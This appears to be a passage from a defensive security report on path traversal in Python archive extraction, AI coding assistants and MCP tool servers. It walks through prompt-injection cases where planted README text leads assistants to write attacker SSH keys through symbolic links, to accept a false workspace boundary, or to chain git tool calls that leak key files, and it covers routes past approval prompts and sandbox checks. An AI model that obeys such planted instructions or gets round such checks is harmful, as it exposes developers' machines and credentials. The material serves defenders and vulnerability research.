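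Python's developers have tried to make unpacking safer for every program that uses the language's tar module. The problem has been publicly listed as CVE-2007-4559 since 2007. *PEP 706*, a Python design proposal, offered extraction filters as the proper fix. A filter is a function that Python calls just before it extracts each member of the archive, and it can change, skip or reject that member.

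There are three built-in filters. `fully_trusted` accepts everything. `tar` removes leading slashes and refuses any name that is still absolute, such as `C:/foo` on Windows. It also follows links already on the disk and refuses any member that would end up outside the destination. `data` applies the `tar` rules and also refuses device files, links to absolute paths and links that lead outside the destination.

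| Python version | Are filters available? | Behaviour if the program doesn't choose a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11 and earlier | Only in releases with the later security update | Trusts the archive fully |
| 3.12 and 3.13 | Yes | Trusts the archive fully |
| 3.14 and later | Yes | Uses `data` |

The first row bears on the APM archive flaw. APM extracted without a filter on every Python version before 3.12, apparently on the assumption that those versions had none. But Viktorin (2023), in *[3.11] gh-102950*, had already added the filters to Python 3.11 in April 2023, and according to Python's packaging rules, all supported versions received them. The tester's Python 3.11.9 came out about a year after Viktorin's change, so it would have had a filter that could refuse the `D:/` name. The Python documentation advises programs to check for the filter itself rather than the version number, and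 that check would probably have prevented this flaw.

The update for Python 3.11 also left out the warning that newer versions gave to programs that didn't choose a filter, so a developer working on 3.11 could easily have missed the change. Zip files need separate protection because the general unpacking function does not accept a filter for them, as Python's *[3.9] gh-102950* notes.

Researchers have since found several ways around the filters. In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* announced five flaws. One, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files anywhere outside the destination even with the `data` filter, according to OSV's *PSF-2025-9* (2025). Another caused Python to extract members that the filter had refused, even in programs set to skip them.

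For people who could not upgrade, Python's advisory recommended rejecting every link whose target contained "..". The accompanying sample code checked only hard links, not symbolic links, according to the documentation for the function it used. It also split each target into two parts, so it would have missed a target such as `../../notes`. Anyone who copied the code into a program got less protection than the written advice would have given. Zip Slip spread in much the same way, through shared code snippets.

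On 4 June 2026, Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-7774] tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory*, reported another flaw, in which links with empty or folder-like names could redirect later archive members. The public record then listed all CPython versions before 3.15.0 as affected, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *[CVE-2026-7774] Cpython*.

Later that month, Ulbrych (2026), in *[CVE-2026-11940] tarfile extraction filter bypass allows escaping the destination directory*, announced a more serious flaw, left over from an incomplete fix the year before. Python could check a symbolic link for one folder and then create it in another. Suppose an archive contains a symbolic link at `a/b/link` that points to `../../notes`. Two steps up from `a/b` is the top of the destination, so the target is inside and the filter accepts the link. The archive also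 contains a hard link at the top level that refers to this symbolic link. In some cases Python created a copy of the symbolic link there, where two steps up leads outside the destination. Fedora, a Linux distribution, included the fix in its Python 3.13.15 packages (Tale, 2026, *Bug 2506029*).

A milder flaw from August 2026, CVE-2026-19672, has a similar cause. The path of a file in an archive can leave the destination folder and come back, as in `../evil/../dest/sub/file`. According to OSV's *PSF-2026-38* (2026), the filter checked the final location, which was inside the destination, but Python created the intermediate folders from the path as written. This left empty folders outside the destination on Linux and similar systems. The attacker had to know the destination folder's name, so unpacking into a randomly named folder prevented this.

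The filters are still worth using because they stop the simple cases, including the name in the APM flaw. The bypasses that appeared in June and August 2026 needed either links or a ".." in a name, so a program that rejects both before extraction is much less exposed to mistakes in the filter. The Python documentation warns that no filter blocks every dangerous feature and that programs should inspect untrusted archives before extracting them.

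### The order of a safe unpacking routine

Most of the steps below come from the Python documentation and the recommended fixes for APM. Their order matters because an installer that rejects a member halfway through extraction may already have written others. The installer should therefore finish every check it can make on the archive before it writes anything.

1. Check the size of the download and compare its digest with the one in the marketplace entry, if there is one. A matching digest shows that the file is the one the marketplace owner chose, but not that it is safe.
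2. Read the list of members without extracting them, and use it to identify the format.
3. Check every name, and reject the whole archive if one fails. The installer should refuse ".." and absolute paths in both Unix and Windows form, whichever system it runs on. It should also refuse unusual characters, repeated names and names that differ only in capital letters, since some file systems treat those as the same file.
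4. Refuse links and device files, and limit the number of files, their total size and the length of their names.
5. Extract into a new temporary folder with a random name, using the `data` filter for tar files. If the filter isn't available, the installer should stop. The operating system should limit the disk space, memory and processor time that extraction can use.
6. Inspect the extracted folder without following links. The installer should confirm that it contains only ordinary files and folders, then check the paths in the manifest. Any scan or content hash should cover these exact files.
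7. Move the folder to its final location. If any step fails, delete the temporary folder and report the error.

For a plugin from git, the installer clones the repository into a temporary folder and continues from step 6. Step 6 would have stopped the APM link flaw, because the installer would have found the link before copying any prompts.

If an installer refuses all links, authors who use them to share one file between several skills have to include separate copies. That seems reasonable for folders of instructions and small scripts. An installer that has to allow links should resolve each one and require its target to be inside the package, both at step 6 and again when it copies the file, since another program could change the link in between. Neither approach protects a developer who opens a repository containing links, because no installer has examined it.

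## File edits that reach the folders an assistant loads from

A coding assistant is likely to open unchecked symbolic links in a cloned repository because its main job is to edit files there. It may also follow instructions in a README that the repository's author wrote.

An edit becomes a loading problem when a program later reads the edited file for commands or instructions. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124*, versions of the code editor Cursor before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a project's `.claude/settings.local.json`, a Claude Code settings file, without asking the developer to approve them. Cursor's built-in assistant could create that file itself, and Cursor would run the commands at the end of the assistant's turn. A containment check would not have prevented this, because the file was inside the project.

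Other programs load files in much the same way. The zsh shell runs `~/.zshrc` each time the developer opens a terminal. Claude Code reads hooks and the list of enabled plugins from `~/.claude/settings.json`. The SSH service, which handles remote logins, accepts the keys listed in `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` in place of a password. All three files are normally outside the project, where an assistant has little reason to write, but a link inside the project can redirect an edit to any of them.

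The harm may come days later, when the developer next opens a terminal, or almost at once. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that non-interactive sessions reload "mods" in `.claude/skills` when their files change. Mods are extensions that can call the assistant's tools. Since the same release, those calls no longer trigger a permission prompt, although deny rules still apply. Editing one of these files can therefore change what the current session does. Three days earlier, Anthropic had restricted a similar route. When shell commands are sandboxed, Claude Code now loads skills from a subfolder's `.claude/skills` only if the developer starts the session in that subfolder or moves it there.

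### The GhostApproval tests

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, reports that six coding assistants followed links out of the project folder: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. Wiz, a cloud security company, sells software to detect this attack. Its researcher Maor Dokhanian told IT Brew that he found the problem while experimenting with the assistants' coding features (*Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*).

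Wiz built a repository with a link called `project_settings.json`, which looked like a configuration file but pointed to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`. The setup steps in the README included adding the attacker's public SSH key to `project_settings.json`. If Ana cloned this repository and asked her assistant to follow the README, the assistant would add the key to her `authorized_keys` file, and the attacker could log in to her machine without a password.

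As The Hacker News points out, this works only if the machine runs an SSH service that the attacker can reach, which many laptops don't. A second version doesn't need SSH because it points the link at `~/.zshrc`, so the attacker's command runs when Ana next opens a terminal. In at least one test of Claude Code, the link led to Claude's own settings file.

The assistants differed mainly in what they showed the developer and when they changed the file.

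| Tool | What the developer saw | When the tool wrote | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the button appeared | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming `project_settings.json` | After approval | Rejected the report; current versions warn about links |
| Augment | Nothing | At once | Considers the behaviour expected; no patch |
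| Cursor | The proposed change, under the link's name | After the developer clicked Accept | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | No fix as of August 2026 |

Claude Code's model identified `project_settings.json` in its reasoning as "actually a zsh configuration file", but the prompt to the user read only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" because the program built it from the path in the request. Amazon Q's model also identified the link before the tool wrote through it.

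Amazon Q and Windsurf let the developer undo the edit but not prevent it. Undoing a change to `~/.zshrc` would still help if the developer did it before opening another terminal. After a change to `authorized_keys`, the attacker could log in before the developer undid it. In either case, a developer who sees a plausible edit to a project file has little reason to reject it.

Augment gave no warning for reads or writes. Wiz pointed a link called `config.json` at a file of fake AWS credentials outside the project and asked Augment whether the project contained AWS keys. Augment read the file and replied that the project had a hardcoded key. If the credentials had been real, the secret would have been in the model's context, and the developer would have believed that it came from the repository.

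These tests show that the attack worked on each tool, but Wiz does not report how often the models followed the README's instructions. A model might refuse to add a stranger's key to a settings file, which would reduce the risk but not fix how the program handles links. The Hacker News also reports that in May 2026 another company, Adversa AI, published the same kind of attack under the name SymJack. It affected six assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Grok Build, so the weakness is not limited to the tools Wiz tested.

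The Hacker News found no sign of GhostApproval in real attacks, but attackers already target the files that assistants load. In June 2026 the outlet reported on the Miasma worm, which planted assistant configuration files in a Microsoft Azure repository. Its payload ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini, and GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. The worm put the files where the assistants already looked for them, so it did not need to redirect an edit.

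### What the vendors fixed

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) lists the fixed versions of the Amazon Q plugin as 2.20 for Visual Studio Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors and 2.7.4 for Eclipse. The fix for Visual Studio is in version 1.94.0.0 of the AWS toolkit. There is no workaround, but the flaw was in the language server, a background program that normally updates itself.

Two sources describe Cursor's flaw differently. According to Wiz, the developer accepted an edit under the link's name and Cursor wrote to the link's target. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Cursor resolved the path and checked that it was inside the project, but if it could not resolve the path, it used the original one and wrote without approval. An attacker could make this step fail by pointing the link at a file that did not exist yet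 or by removing read permission from the path.

The second version is more serious because the developer gets no prompt. The attacker could also replace the helper program for Cursor's sandbox so that later commands ran without the sandbox. The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato AI Labs, so the public record may combine two findings. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.

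Wiz listed Augment and Windsurf as "In Progress" when it published. As of August 2026, according to clinesec's *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain*, Augment had told the news site SC Media that it had reproduced the findings but considered the behaviour expected and would not issue a patch. Windsurf had released no fix and had not answered press inquiries.

The Windsurf editor has since become Devin Desktop (Anthropic, *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026*, 2026), so a fix may appear under either name. Until then, The Hacker News's advice not to use either tool on untrusted repositories seems right.

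### The dispute over Claude Code

Wiz sent its report to Anthropic on 14 February 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model". The developer has to confirm trust in a folder before starting a session there, and in Wiz's test the developer then approved the edit. Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information, and that a developer who sees only `project_settings.json` cannot make a meaningful decision about `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`.

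Anthropic has a good point that the developer has already allowed a lot by trusting the folder. According to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), choosing to proceed at the trust dialog lets Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. An attacker could therefore include a hook in a hostile repository without having to persuade a model to edit anything. The link adds little risk for a developer who trusts folders without looking inside.

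It adds more for a developer who looks first, since they could read every script and settings file in Wiz's repository and find only a setup instruction and what appeared to be a configuration file. According to the same GitLab advisory, the trust dialog did not properly explain this permission until Anthropic reworded the dialog in 2025. The new wording helps developers make a better-informed choice, but the permission GitLab describes covers files in the folder, not the developer's login file.

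Folder trust is not always reliable either. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) describes a flaw that let a crafted repository bypass Claude Code's trust dialog. Claude Code relied on a git file called `commondir` to decide whether to trust a folder, but did not validate the file's contents. Wiz did not use this flaw, but it weakens any defence that depends on the developer having seen the dialog.

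Anthropic has accepted other link flaws as vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes one that let Claude Code read a file through a link even when the user had explicitly denied access to that file. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.7. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes another, in which a sandboxed command could create a link and Claude Code's unsandboxed part then wrote through it to a location outside the project without asking. The developer had not given permission in either case but had said yes in Wiz's test, which may explain why Anthropic treated that one differently.

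That distinction holds only if the developer approved the write that took place. Wiz has the better argument on this point, because the prompt described a different file. AWS was also less willing to treat folder trust as decisive. CVE-2026-12957 let Amazon Q automatically run commands from a project's configuration, and AWS treats it as a flaw in its bulletin even though the developer first had to trust the workspace. SecurityWeek notes that such commands could capture a signed-in developer's cloud credentials.

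Published accounts differ on when Claude Code began to warn about links. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that, after an internal review, it had shipped the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report. The Hacker News repeats this date. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* instead says Anthropic added the warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings.

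ITPro's date probably comes from Wiz's statement that versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn the user. Anthropic's latest version on 5 June was 2.1.165, so 2.1.173 came out in the weeks before Wiz published. But Wiz does not say that 2.1.173 was the first version with the warning.

Anthropic's date seems to conflict with Wiz's report, which lists version 2.1.42, a later release than 2.1.32, as affected. The February warning may have missed Wiz's case, or Wiz may have listed a different version from the one in its screenshots. SymJack's success against Claude Code, published in May, is some evidence that the warning had a gap, although The Hacker News doesn't give the version that Adversa AI tested. Version 2.1.173 is the earliest for which Wiz confirms the warning, so a developer who wants it should use that version or later.

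### Writes that avoided the approval check

Other flaws let an assistant write to files outside the project, or to protected files inside it, without a misleading prompt. *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes one in Windsurf that needed no symbolic link. HiddenLayer put hidden instructions in a README. The instructions imitated the background information that the editor gives its model and stated that the developer's workspace was the whole `C:\` drive. They then told the model to read a file in another folder and overwrite it.

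Windsurf did both even with automatic execution turned off and its file-writing tool on the deny list. The project boundary seems to have existed only in text that the model read, and the attacker could add text that contradicted it. A file tool that compared the resolved path with the real workspace folder would have rejected the request whatever the README contained.

HiddenLayer lists versions 1.12.12 and older as affected, while GCVE's *GHSA-gxc9-77c7-jmqm* (2025) lists all versions. Neither gives a fixed version. HiddenLayer rates the severity 9.8 out of 10, assuming that the attack needs no action from the user. That score seems too high, since someone has to open the project and have the assistant process the README. Wiz later found Windsurf writing outside the project by another route, so HiddenLayer's report had not led to a general restriction on where the editor could write.

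In Claude Code, CVE-2026-25722 depended on the working directory. Claude Code asks before writing to some protected folders, including `.claude`. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25722* (2026), versions before 2.0.57 did not properly validate a change of directory combined with a write. If a shell command first moved into `.claude` and then wrote to `settings.json`, the second path would not include the protected folder's name, so a check of that path alone would miss the problem. The attacker still had to get text into the model's context that led it to issue such a command.

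Exploit Intel scores this flaw 9.1 under an older version of the severity scale, and OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) scores it 7.7 under the current one. The lower score gives more weight to the conditions an attack requires.

Anthropic disclosed two similar flaws the same week. In OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), a command that passed text through the editing program `sed` bypassed the restrictions on file writes. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), a special form of zsh redirection allowed writes outside the working directory without a prompt.

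All three flaws come from reading a shell command's text to predict which files it will change. A shell offers many ways to write a file, and a checker has to recognise each one. Anthropic was still finding gaps in November 2026, when it extended its path checks for `cp` and `mv` to commands written with a full path, such as `/bin/cp`.

CVE-2026-55607 combined link following with git worktrees, which are additional working copies of a repository. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), Claude Code allowed a worktree to be named `.git`, which git reserves for its own data, and could move to worktrees outside the area its sandbox covered. By combining these behaviors with symbolic links and a git feature that runs a program to detect changed files, an attacker could overwrite `.zshenv` in the user's home folder. zsh runs that file whenever it starts, so the attacker's code would run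 outside the macOS sandbox.

The developer had to clone a hostile repository containing planted instructions and run Claude Code on it. The flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) dates the public record to 29 June 2026, nearly a month before GitLab's page.

### What an approval prompt has to show

When Ana approves an edit, she agrees to let certain text go into a certain file, so the prompt has to identify the file that the write will actually change. For Wiz's test, an adequate prompt might look like this:

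```text
Write to /home/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys?
This file is outside your project.
The link project_settings.json leads to it.
SSH uses this file to decide who can log in to your account.
The edit adds one line: [full text of the line]
```

The first three lines follow Wiz's advice to resolve links before asking and to warn about any target outside the project. The fourth is necessary because location alone does not show what an edit will do. Cursor's hook file was inside the project, and so are many build settings that run commands.

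Anthropic made a similar distinction in Claude Code 2.1.160, released in early June 2026. It now prompts the user before writing to shell start-up files, git settings and build-tool files such as `.npmrc` and `.pre-commit-config.yaml`, even in the mode that accepts other edits automatically. Only the mode that bypasses permissions skips this prompt.

Ana also needs to see the whole change, since a long edit can hide one harmful line. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has not let a developer approve a call from its list of recently blocked actions unless the developer can read the whole call. A terminal window too short to show the call therefore also prevents approval.

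The program has to determine these facts itself. In Wiz's tests the model correctly identified the link's target, but HiddenLayer's README gave the model a false project folder, and a prompt based on the model's description could repeat that error. If the program can't resolve a path, it should refuse the write. Cursor continued with the unresolved path, which gave attackers a way to bypass its check.

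The assistant must not change the file before Ana answers, and afterwards it should write only to the target it showed her. Another process could redirect the link while the prompt is on the screen, so the assistant should recheck the target as part of the write and ask her again if it has changed.

These requirements suit a file-editing tool, which receives one path and one piece of text. They are much harder to meet for a shell command, as the three February flaws show. A prompt can display the full command, but neither the developer nor the program can always tell which files the command will change. Limits that the operating system enforces are a better control for shell commands.

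Prompts also become less useful as they become more frequent, because a developer who has approved fifty harmless edits may not read the next one closely. A tool can reduce the number of prompts by refusing some edits. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. The setting doesn't apply to shell commands. The restriction interferes little with most projects, since an assistant rarely needs to edit a developer's login keys or shell settings.

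A developer who has already used an affected tool on an unfamiliar repository should inspect the likely targets, such as `~/.zshrc`, `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` and the assistant's own settings. `git status` will not show changes to these files because it covers only the project. The Hacker News suggests checking whether their modification times fall within the session. An attacker whose code has already run could have reset those times, so it is safer to read the files as well.

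## Path arguments passed to tool servers

When a coding assistant edits a file with its own tools, the same program asks for approval and writes the file. With an MCP server, the assistant asks the developer for approval, but a separate process opens the file. The approval prompt can therefore describe the request accurately without showing which file the server will open.

### Why approving a call does not confine the server

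Suppose Ana's `formatter` plugin includes an MCP server. Claude Code exchanges messages with the server over standard input and output. One of the server's tools, `read_style`, reads a file from the `styles` folder of her project, `/home/ana/shop`. To use it, the model writes the arguments, and the assistant sends them to the server:

```json
{"name": "read_style", "arguments": {"file": "team.json"}}
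```

The tool's schema only requires the `file` argument to be text. The server joins that text to the path of the `styles` folder and opens the result. If the model has followed a planted instruction, it may write `../../notes/clients.md`. A server without a containment check would return Ana's client notes as an ordinary tool result.

Claude Code may ask Ana before it sends the request, but her answer decides only whether the request is sent. The server is already running under her account and can open any file she can. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to the protocol. A client can tell a server to work in certain folders, called roots, but the specification leaves it to each server, or the program hosting it, to enforce any limit on file access.

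The assistant also can't reliably show Ana the file behind the request, as it can for its own edits. It lacks information about which folder the server will join to `file` and what a library inside the server will do with the result. Huang and colleagues suggest adding to each tool's definition a field that lists the folders the tool needs. The assistant could show Ana those folders before she approves the request and then restrict the server process to them.

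They call the flaw filesystem capability laundering and define it with two sets. Reach(*t*) contains every file an attacker could make tool *t* read or write by influencing its arguments. B(*t*, *d*) contains the access that the tool's description and its deployment *d* justify. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch options, the intended workspace and the files on the disk. A tool has the flaw when Reach(*t*) ⊄ B(*t*, *d*), which means an attacker can get at least one kind of unjustified access.

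The hard part of identifying a path traversal flaw is deciding which files the tool is meant to open. A general file reader may be meant to open any file, while a tool for one repository is not, so the same code can be flawed in one deployment and sound in another. A folder in the launch options is strong evidence that access should be limited to that folder, but a tool name such as `read_build_log` is weak evidence of a limit because a project may keep its build logs anywhere.

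### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` is a reference server that lets a model run git operations. A developer can limit it to one repository by starting it with the `--repository` option. Each tool call also has a `repo_path` argument that specifies which repository to use.

The security company Cyata found the first two flaws and describes them in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. In CVE-2025-68145, the server used the `repo_path` it received without comparing it with the configured repository, so a model could work in any repository that the developer's account could open. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes the repository check as incomplete, but the code that Cyata published contains no check.

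According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the corrected server resolves the requested path and the configured repository's path, following symbolic links, and requires the first to be inside the second. The fix doesn't protect a developer who starts the server without `--repository`, because the server then has no configured repository to check against.

CVE-2025-68143 is a flaw in `git_init`, the mcp-server-git tool that created repositories. The server's other tools worked only in existing repositories. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), `git_init` could create one in any folder the server process could access, and the other tools could then work there too. Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25.

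Another flaw, CVE-2026-27735, remained after both fixes. The `git_add` tool takes a list of paths and stages those files, copying their contents into git's database for the next commit. According to MITRE's *mcp-server-git* (2026), the tool did not check that the paths were inside the repository. Git's own command refuses files outside the repository, but the server called a function in the Python library GitPython that accepted relative paths containing "..". Version 2026.1.14 uses git's command instead.

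Cyata advised users to install 2025.12.18 or later, but 2025.12.18 still had the `git_add` flaw. Developers should therefore use 2026.1.14 or later. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version for the missing repository check, while GitLab lists 2025.12.18, but this difference doesn't matter for developers who use 2026.1.14 or later.

The published severity ratings differ widely. He et al. rate both 2025 flaws as critical, but MITRE's record lists the `git_init` flaw at 6.5 out of 10. For the `git_add` flaw, MITRE's record lists a score of 6.4, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) lists 8.1 under an older version of the scale. The medium scores seem closer to the real risk because, as with APM's manifest flaw, an attacker still needs a later step, such as a commit and push, to get the file's contents off the machine.

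### Why a check on each call can miss the sequence

A sequence like the one below, which turns Ana's SSH folder into a repository, ends in a leak. `git_init` and `git_add` each look fairly harmless alone because neither returns the contents of a file.

| Call | Effect | Result of a check limited to that call |
|---|---|---|
| `git_init` on `/home/ana/.ssh` | Turns the folder into a repository | The reply contains no file contents |
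| `git_add` for a key file in that folder | Copies the key into git's database | The file is inside the named repository |
| `git_diff_staged` on the same folder | Returns the key to the model | The folder is a valid repository |

These checks fail because they take the boundary from the repository named in the call, which the attacker has just had the model create. A check against the folder Ana configured at launch would stop the sequence at `git_init`. Ana might also stop it there if the prompt shows the folder's path and she reads it.

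In CVE-2026-27735, the repository is legitimate and the outside path appears only in the `git_add` call, which returns only a confirmation that the file is staged. The `git_diff_staged` call then specifies Ana's own project, but its result contains the outside file. A filter that examined only calls returning file contents would find nothing suspicious in the `git_diff_staged` arguments, so the server has to check each path when it stages the file.

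An attacker can also combine tools from different servers. Cyata showed that an attacker could run code by using `git_init` with any tool that writes files. The file tool wrote a command into the new repository's configuration, and git ran it during a later `git_add`. Anthropic had marked Cyata's first report, from June 2025, as informative, meaning that it did not accept the reported issue as a vulnerability. It reopened the report in July, after Cyata sent the code-execution findings. These included CVE-2025-68144, in which text passed to `git_diff` could make git overwrite a file the attacker chose.

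Some sequences of tool calls can cause harm even if every path is checked correctly. In an example from Huang and colleagues, one tool writes an attacker's text to a permitted file and another later reads it. Both tools stay inside their boundaries, and the harm comes from what the second tool does with the text.

### How many servers have such flaws

Huang and colleagues built a system called MCP-FSD to find out how common these flaws are. It collects servers from public registries, searches their code for suspect file operations and tests some of the results by running them. The unit being counted changes between these stages.

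| Stage | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 21,097 | Listings in nine registries |
| Startup attempts | 7,222 | Local open-source servers |
| Triage | 4,806 | Servers that started and listed their tools |
| Static analysis | 4,292 | Servers with results |
| Flagged | 2,818 | Servers with at least one suspected flaw |
| Confirmed | 150 | Pairs of a tool and an inferred boundary |

The 150 confirmed cases are not 150 servers, and dividing them by 2,818 would not give a confirmation rate. MCP-FSD also tested only candidates that seemed likely to return file contents.

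During triage, 787 of the 4,806 servers (16.4%) appeared to handle files even though a language model had not classified them as file system servers. These servers are not necessarily flawed, since a server that stores a model's memories, for example, has a good reason to write files.

For the static analysis, a language model read the source code without running it and looked for path arguments that reached a file operation without adequate validation. It flagged 65.7% of the servers that had results. Huang and colleagues also report this as 13.4% of the catalogue, but that figure may understate the problem because they had results for only a fifth of the listings.

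The 2,818 flagged servers contained 10,304 suspect places in the code. Huang and colleagues classified 61.6% of these as faulty checks, such as a text comparison that accepts a neighbouring folder with a similar name, a flaw Anthropic's Filesystem server once had. Another 36.4% had no validation. Only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases involved getting past an explicit check, so missing checks may account for a larger share of real leaks than of the places flagged by static analysis.

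Python servers accounted for 53.8% of the findings with no validation, and Node servers accounted for 57% to 63% of each type of faulty check. Huang and colleagues attribute the Node pattern to the protocol's TypeScript development kit, which lacks a built-in function for keeping a path inside a folder. This explanation is plausible, but Node files produced 54.3% of all findings, so Node is only slightly overrepresented among faulty checks. A shared function for keeping paths inside a folder would help in both languages.

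In 144 of the 150 confirmed cases (96%), an attacker could exploit the tool by passing a bare path in the argument, without crafting a special file. The other six cases needed the path inside a validly formatted file, such as a Word document or a 3D model. The 96% is partly due to MCP-FSD selecting tools with a path-like argument as candidates.

Huang and colleagues began every test with the tool call, assuming that the model would make it. Their figures therefore don't measure how often planted text would lead a model to make the call.

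### The three-run test

Before testing a tool, MCP-FSD infers which folders it needs to read or write. It places a fake credential file outside those folders and a harmless file inside them. It then runs the tool three times:

1. The attack runs without a sandbox. In the standard form of the test, the tool's response must contain the fake credential.
2. An ordinary request runs in a sandbox that enforces the inferred boundary. It must succeed, which shows that the sandbox has not simply broken the tool.
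3. The attack runs again in the same sandbox. This time the response must not contain the credential.

For the `git_add` flaw, the boundary allowed read and write access to the workspace and read-only access to the server's dependency folders. Each run staged a file and then requested a diff. In the first run, the diff returned the fake credential. In the second, both calls worked on a file in the workspace. In the third, the operating system denied access to the credential.

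The test is good evidence that a tool can return a file from outside the inferred boundary. In 136 of the 150 cases, the exact secret appeared in the first run but not in the third. In the other 14, the evidence was something else, such as a file the tool had written or a change in the form of its response.

Whether such a result is a vulnerability depends on the boundary. A language model drafted each boundary from the server's launch options and the tool's schema and description, and MCP-FSD then widened the draft to cover paths found in the code. Huang and colleagues did not measure how often these boundaries were right. If a boundary is too narrow, the credential may sit in a folder the tool is supposed to read, and the test will count normal behaviour as a leak. A successful ordinary request doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the tool can perform one permitted action.

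The sample also over-represents servers that are easy to start. About 86% of the Python servers and 73% of the Node servers started, compared with 23.5% of the Go servers and 11.9% of the Rust servers. Of the servers that started, 84% came from a single registry, PulseMCP. The results therefore provide little evidence about servers in other languages and none about hosted services, which Huang and colleagues excluded.

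A case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack in the third run, so the sandbox's perfect record across the 150 cases is a result of the selection. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that operating-system isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries". To support that, they would need to count the tools that leaked in the first run and then either failed on the ordinary request or leaked again inside the sandbox. An empty response without an explicit refusal also counts as a pass in the third run, although such a response doesn't show what the sandbox blocked.

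The test mostly measures file reads, although Huang and colleagues examined a few file writes separately. The mcp-architect server put a caller-supplied project identifier into a storage path and wrote a test file outside its storage folder. A survey that looks only for leaked text in responses would miss most flaws of this kind.

### What published vulnerabilities add

He and colleagues searched for vulnerability records that mentioned MCP and became public between January 2025 and February 2026. Most of the 119 results used the initials for something else, such as chip packaging. They ended up with 24 vulnerabilities, of which seven were command injection, five were path traversal and four allowed remote code execution in other ways. Eleven of the 24 were in servers, and the rest were in clients and development kits.

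Path traversal therefore accounts for about a fifth of the published flaws, but this figure doesn't measure how many servers have it. Flaws are recorded only after someone looks for and reports them, and Anthropic's Git server alone contributed three of the 24.

This may also explain why Huang and colleagues could confirm 150 cases when the published record had five. They searched the code of thousands of servers, many of which may never have had a security review, then ran selected tools. They chose 13 findings to report to maintainers. In the abstract they call these security advisories, but in the body of the paper they describe fixes and identifiers as still pending. It is unclear whether the 13 include the two Git flaws.

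Neither dataset shows what proportion of MCP servers an attacker could exploit. The closest figure is the 65.7% that static analysis flagged, which covers only suspected flaws in a selected group of servers. Together, the two datasets support the narrower conclusion that path traversal is a recurring flaw in MCP servers and that even a widely used reference server had it.

### A written rule that Python later runs

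A flaw in PraisonAI, a framework for running teams of AI agents, shows how easily letting a tool write outside its folder can lead to code execution.

PraisonAI's MCP server lets a model save rules as files in `~/.praison/rules/`. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-44336 Detail*, the tool `rules.create` joined the rule's name to that folder without checking that the resulting path stayed inside it. A caller could therefore use ".." in the name to write a file with any contents anywhere the user could write.

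Developers normally use `.pth` files to tell Python where to find modules. At start-up, Python reads these files from its package folders and executes any line that begins with `import`. If an attacker used `rules.create` to write a `.pth` file with such a line to one of those folders, Python would run the attacker's code when the user next started a Python program, even one unrelated to PraisonAI.

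The database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the full advisory under MITRE's category for path traversal. According to the advisory, the attack worked on Windows with Python 3.14 in four successive runs. The test script created the user's package folder if it was missing. The vulnerable tool can't do that, so a real attack needs the folder to exist already. NVD's statement that the code would run in any later Python process is slightly too broad, since a Python virtual environment normally ignores the user's package folder. These conditions limit where the attack works, but many developers' machines probably meet them.

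GitHub scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10. The server can take requests over HTTP, and by default it required no key for them, so another program on the same machine could call the tool without involving a model. The server also never checked the arguments it received against its own schema. Enforcing the schema would not have stopped this attack, because PraisonAI generated the schema from the function's parameters, and a path with ".." steps is still valid text.

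PraisonAI fixed the three tools for creating, showing and deleting rules in version 4.6.34 but left `workflow.show` unchanged, although the first advisory had named it too. According to OSV's *PraisonAI vulnerable to unauthenticated arbitrary file read via MCP workflow.show, workflow.validate, deploy.validate*, `workflow.show` and two related tools could still read files anywhere until version 4.6.40. The entry states that the first advisory had not mentioned the two related tools, but that advisory's suggested fixes include a check for `workflow.validate`. As in APM and OpenClaw, the developers did not apply a suitable check everywhere it was needed.

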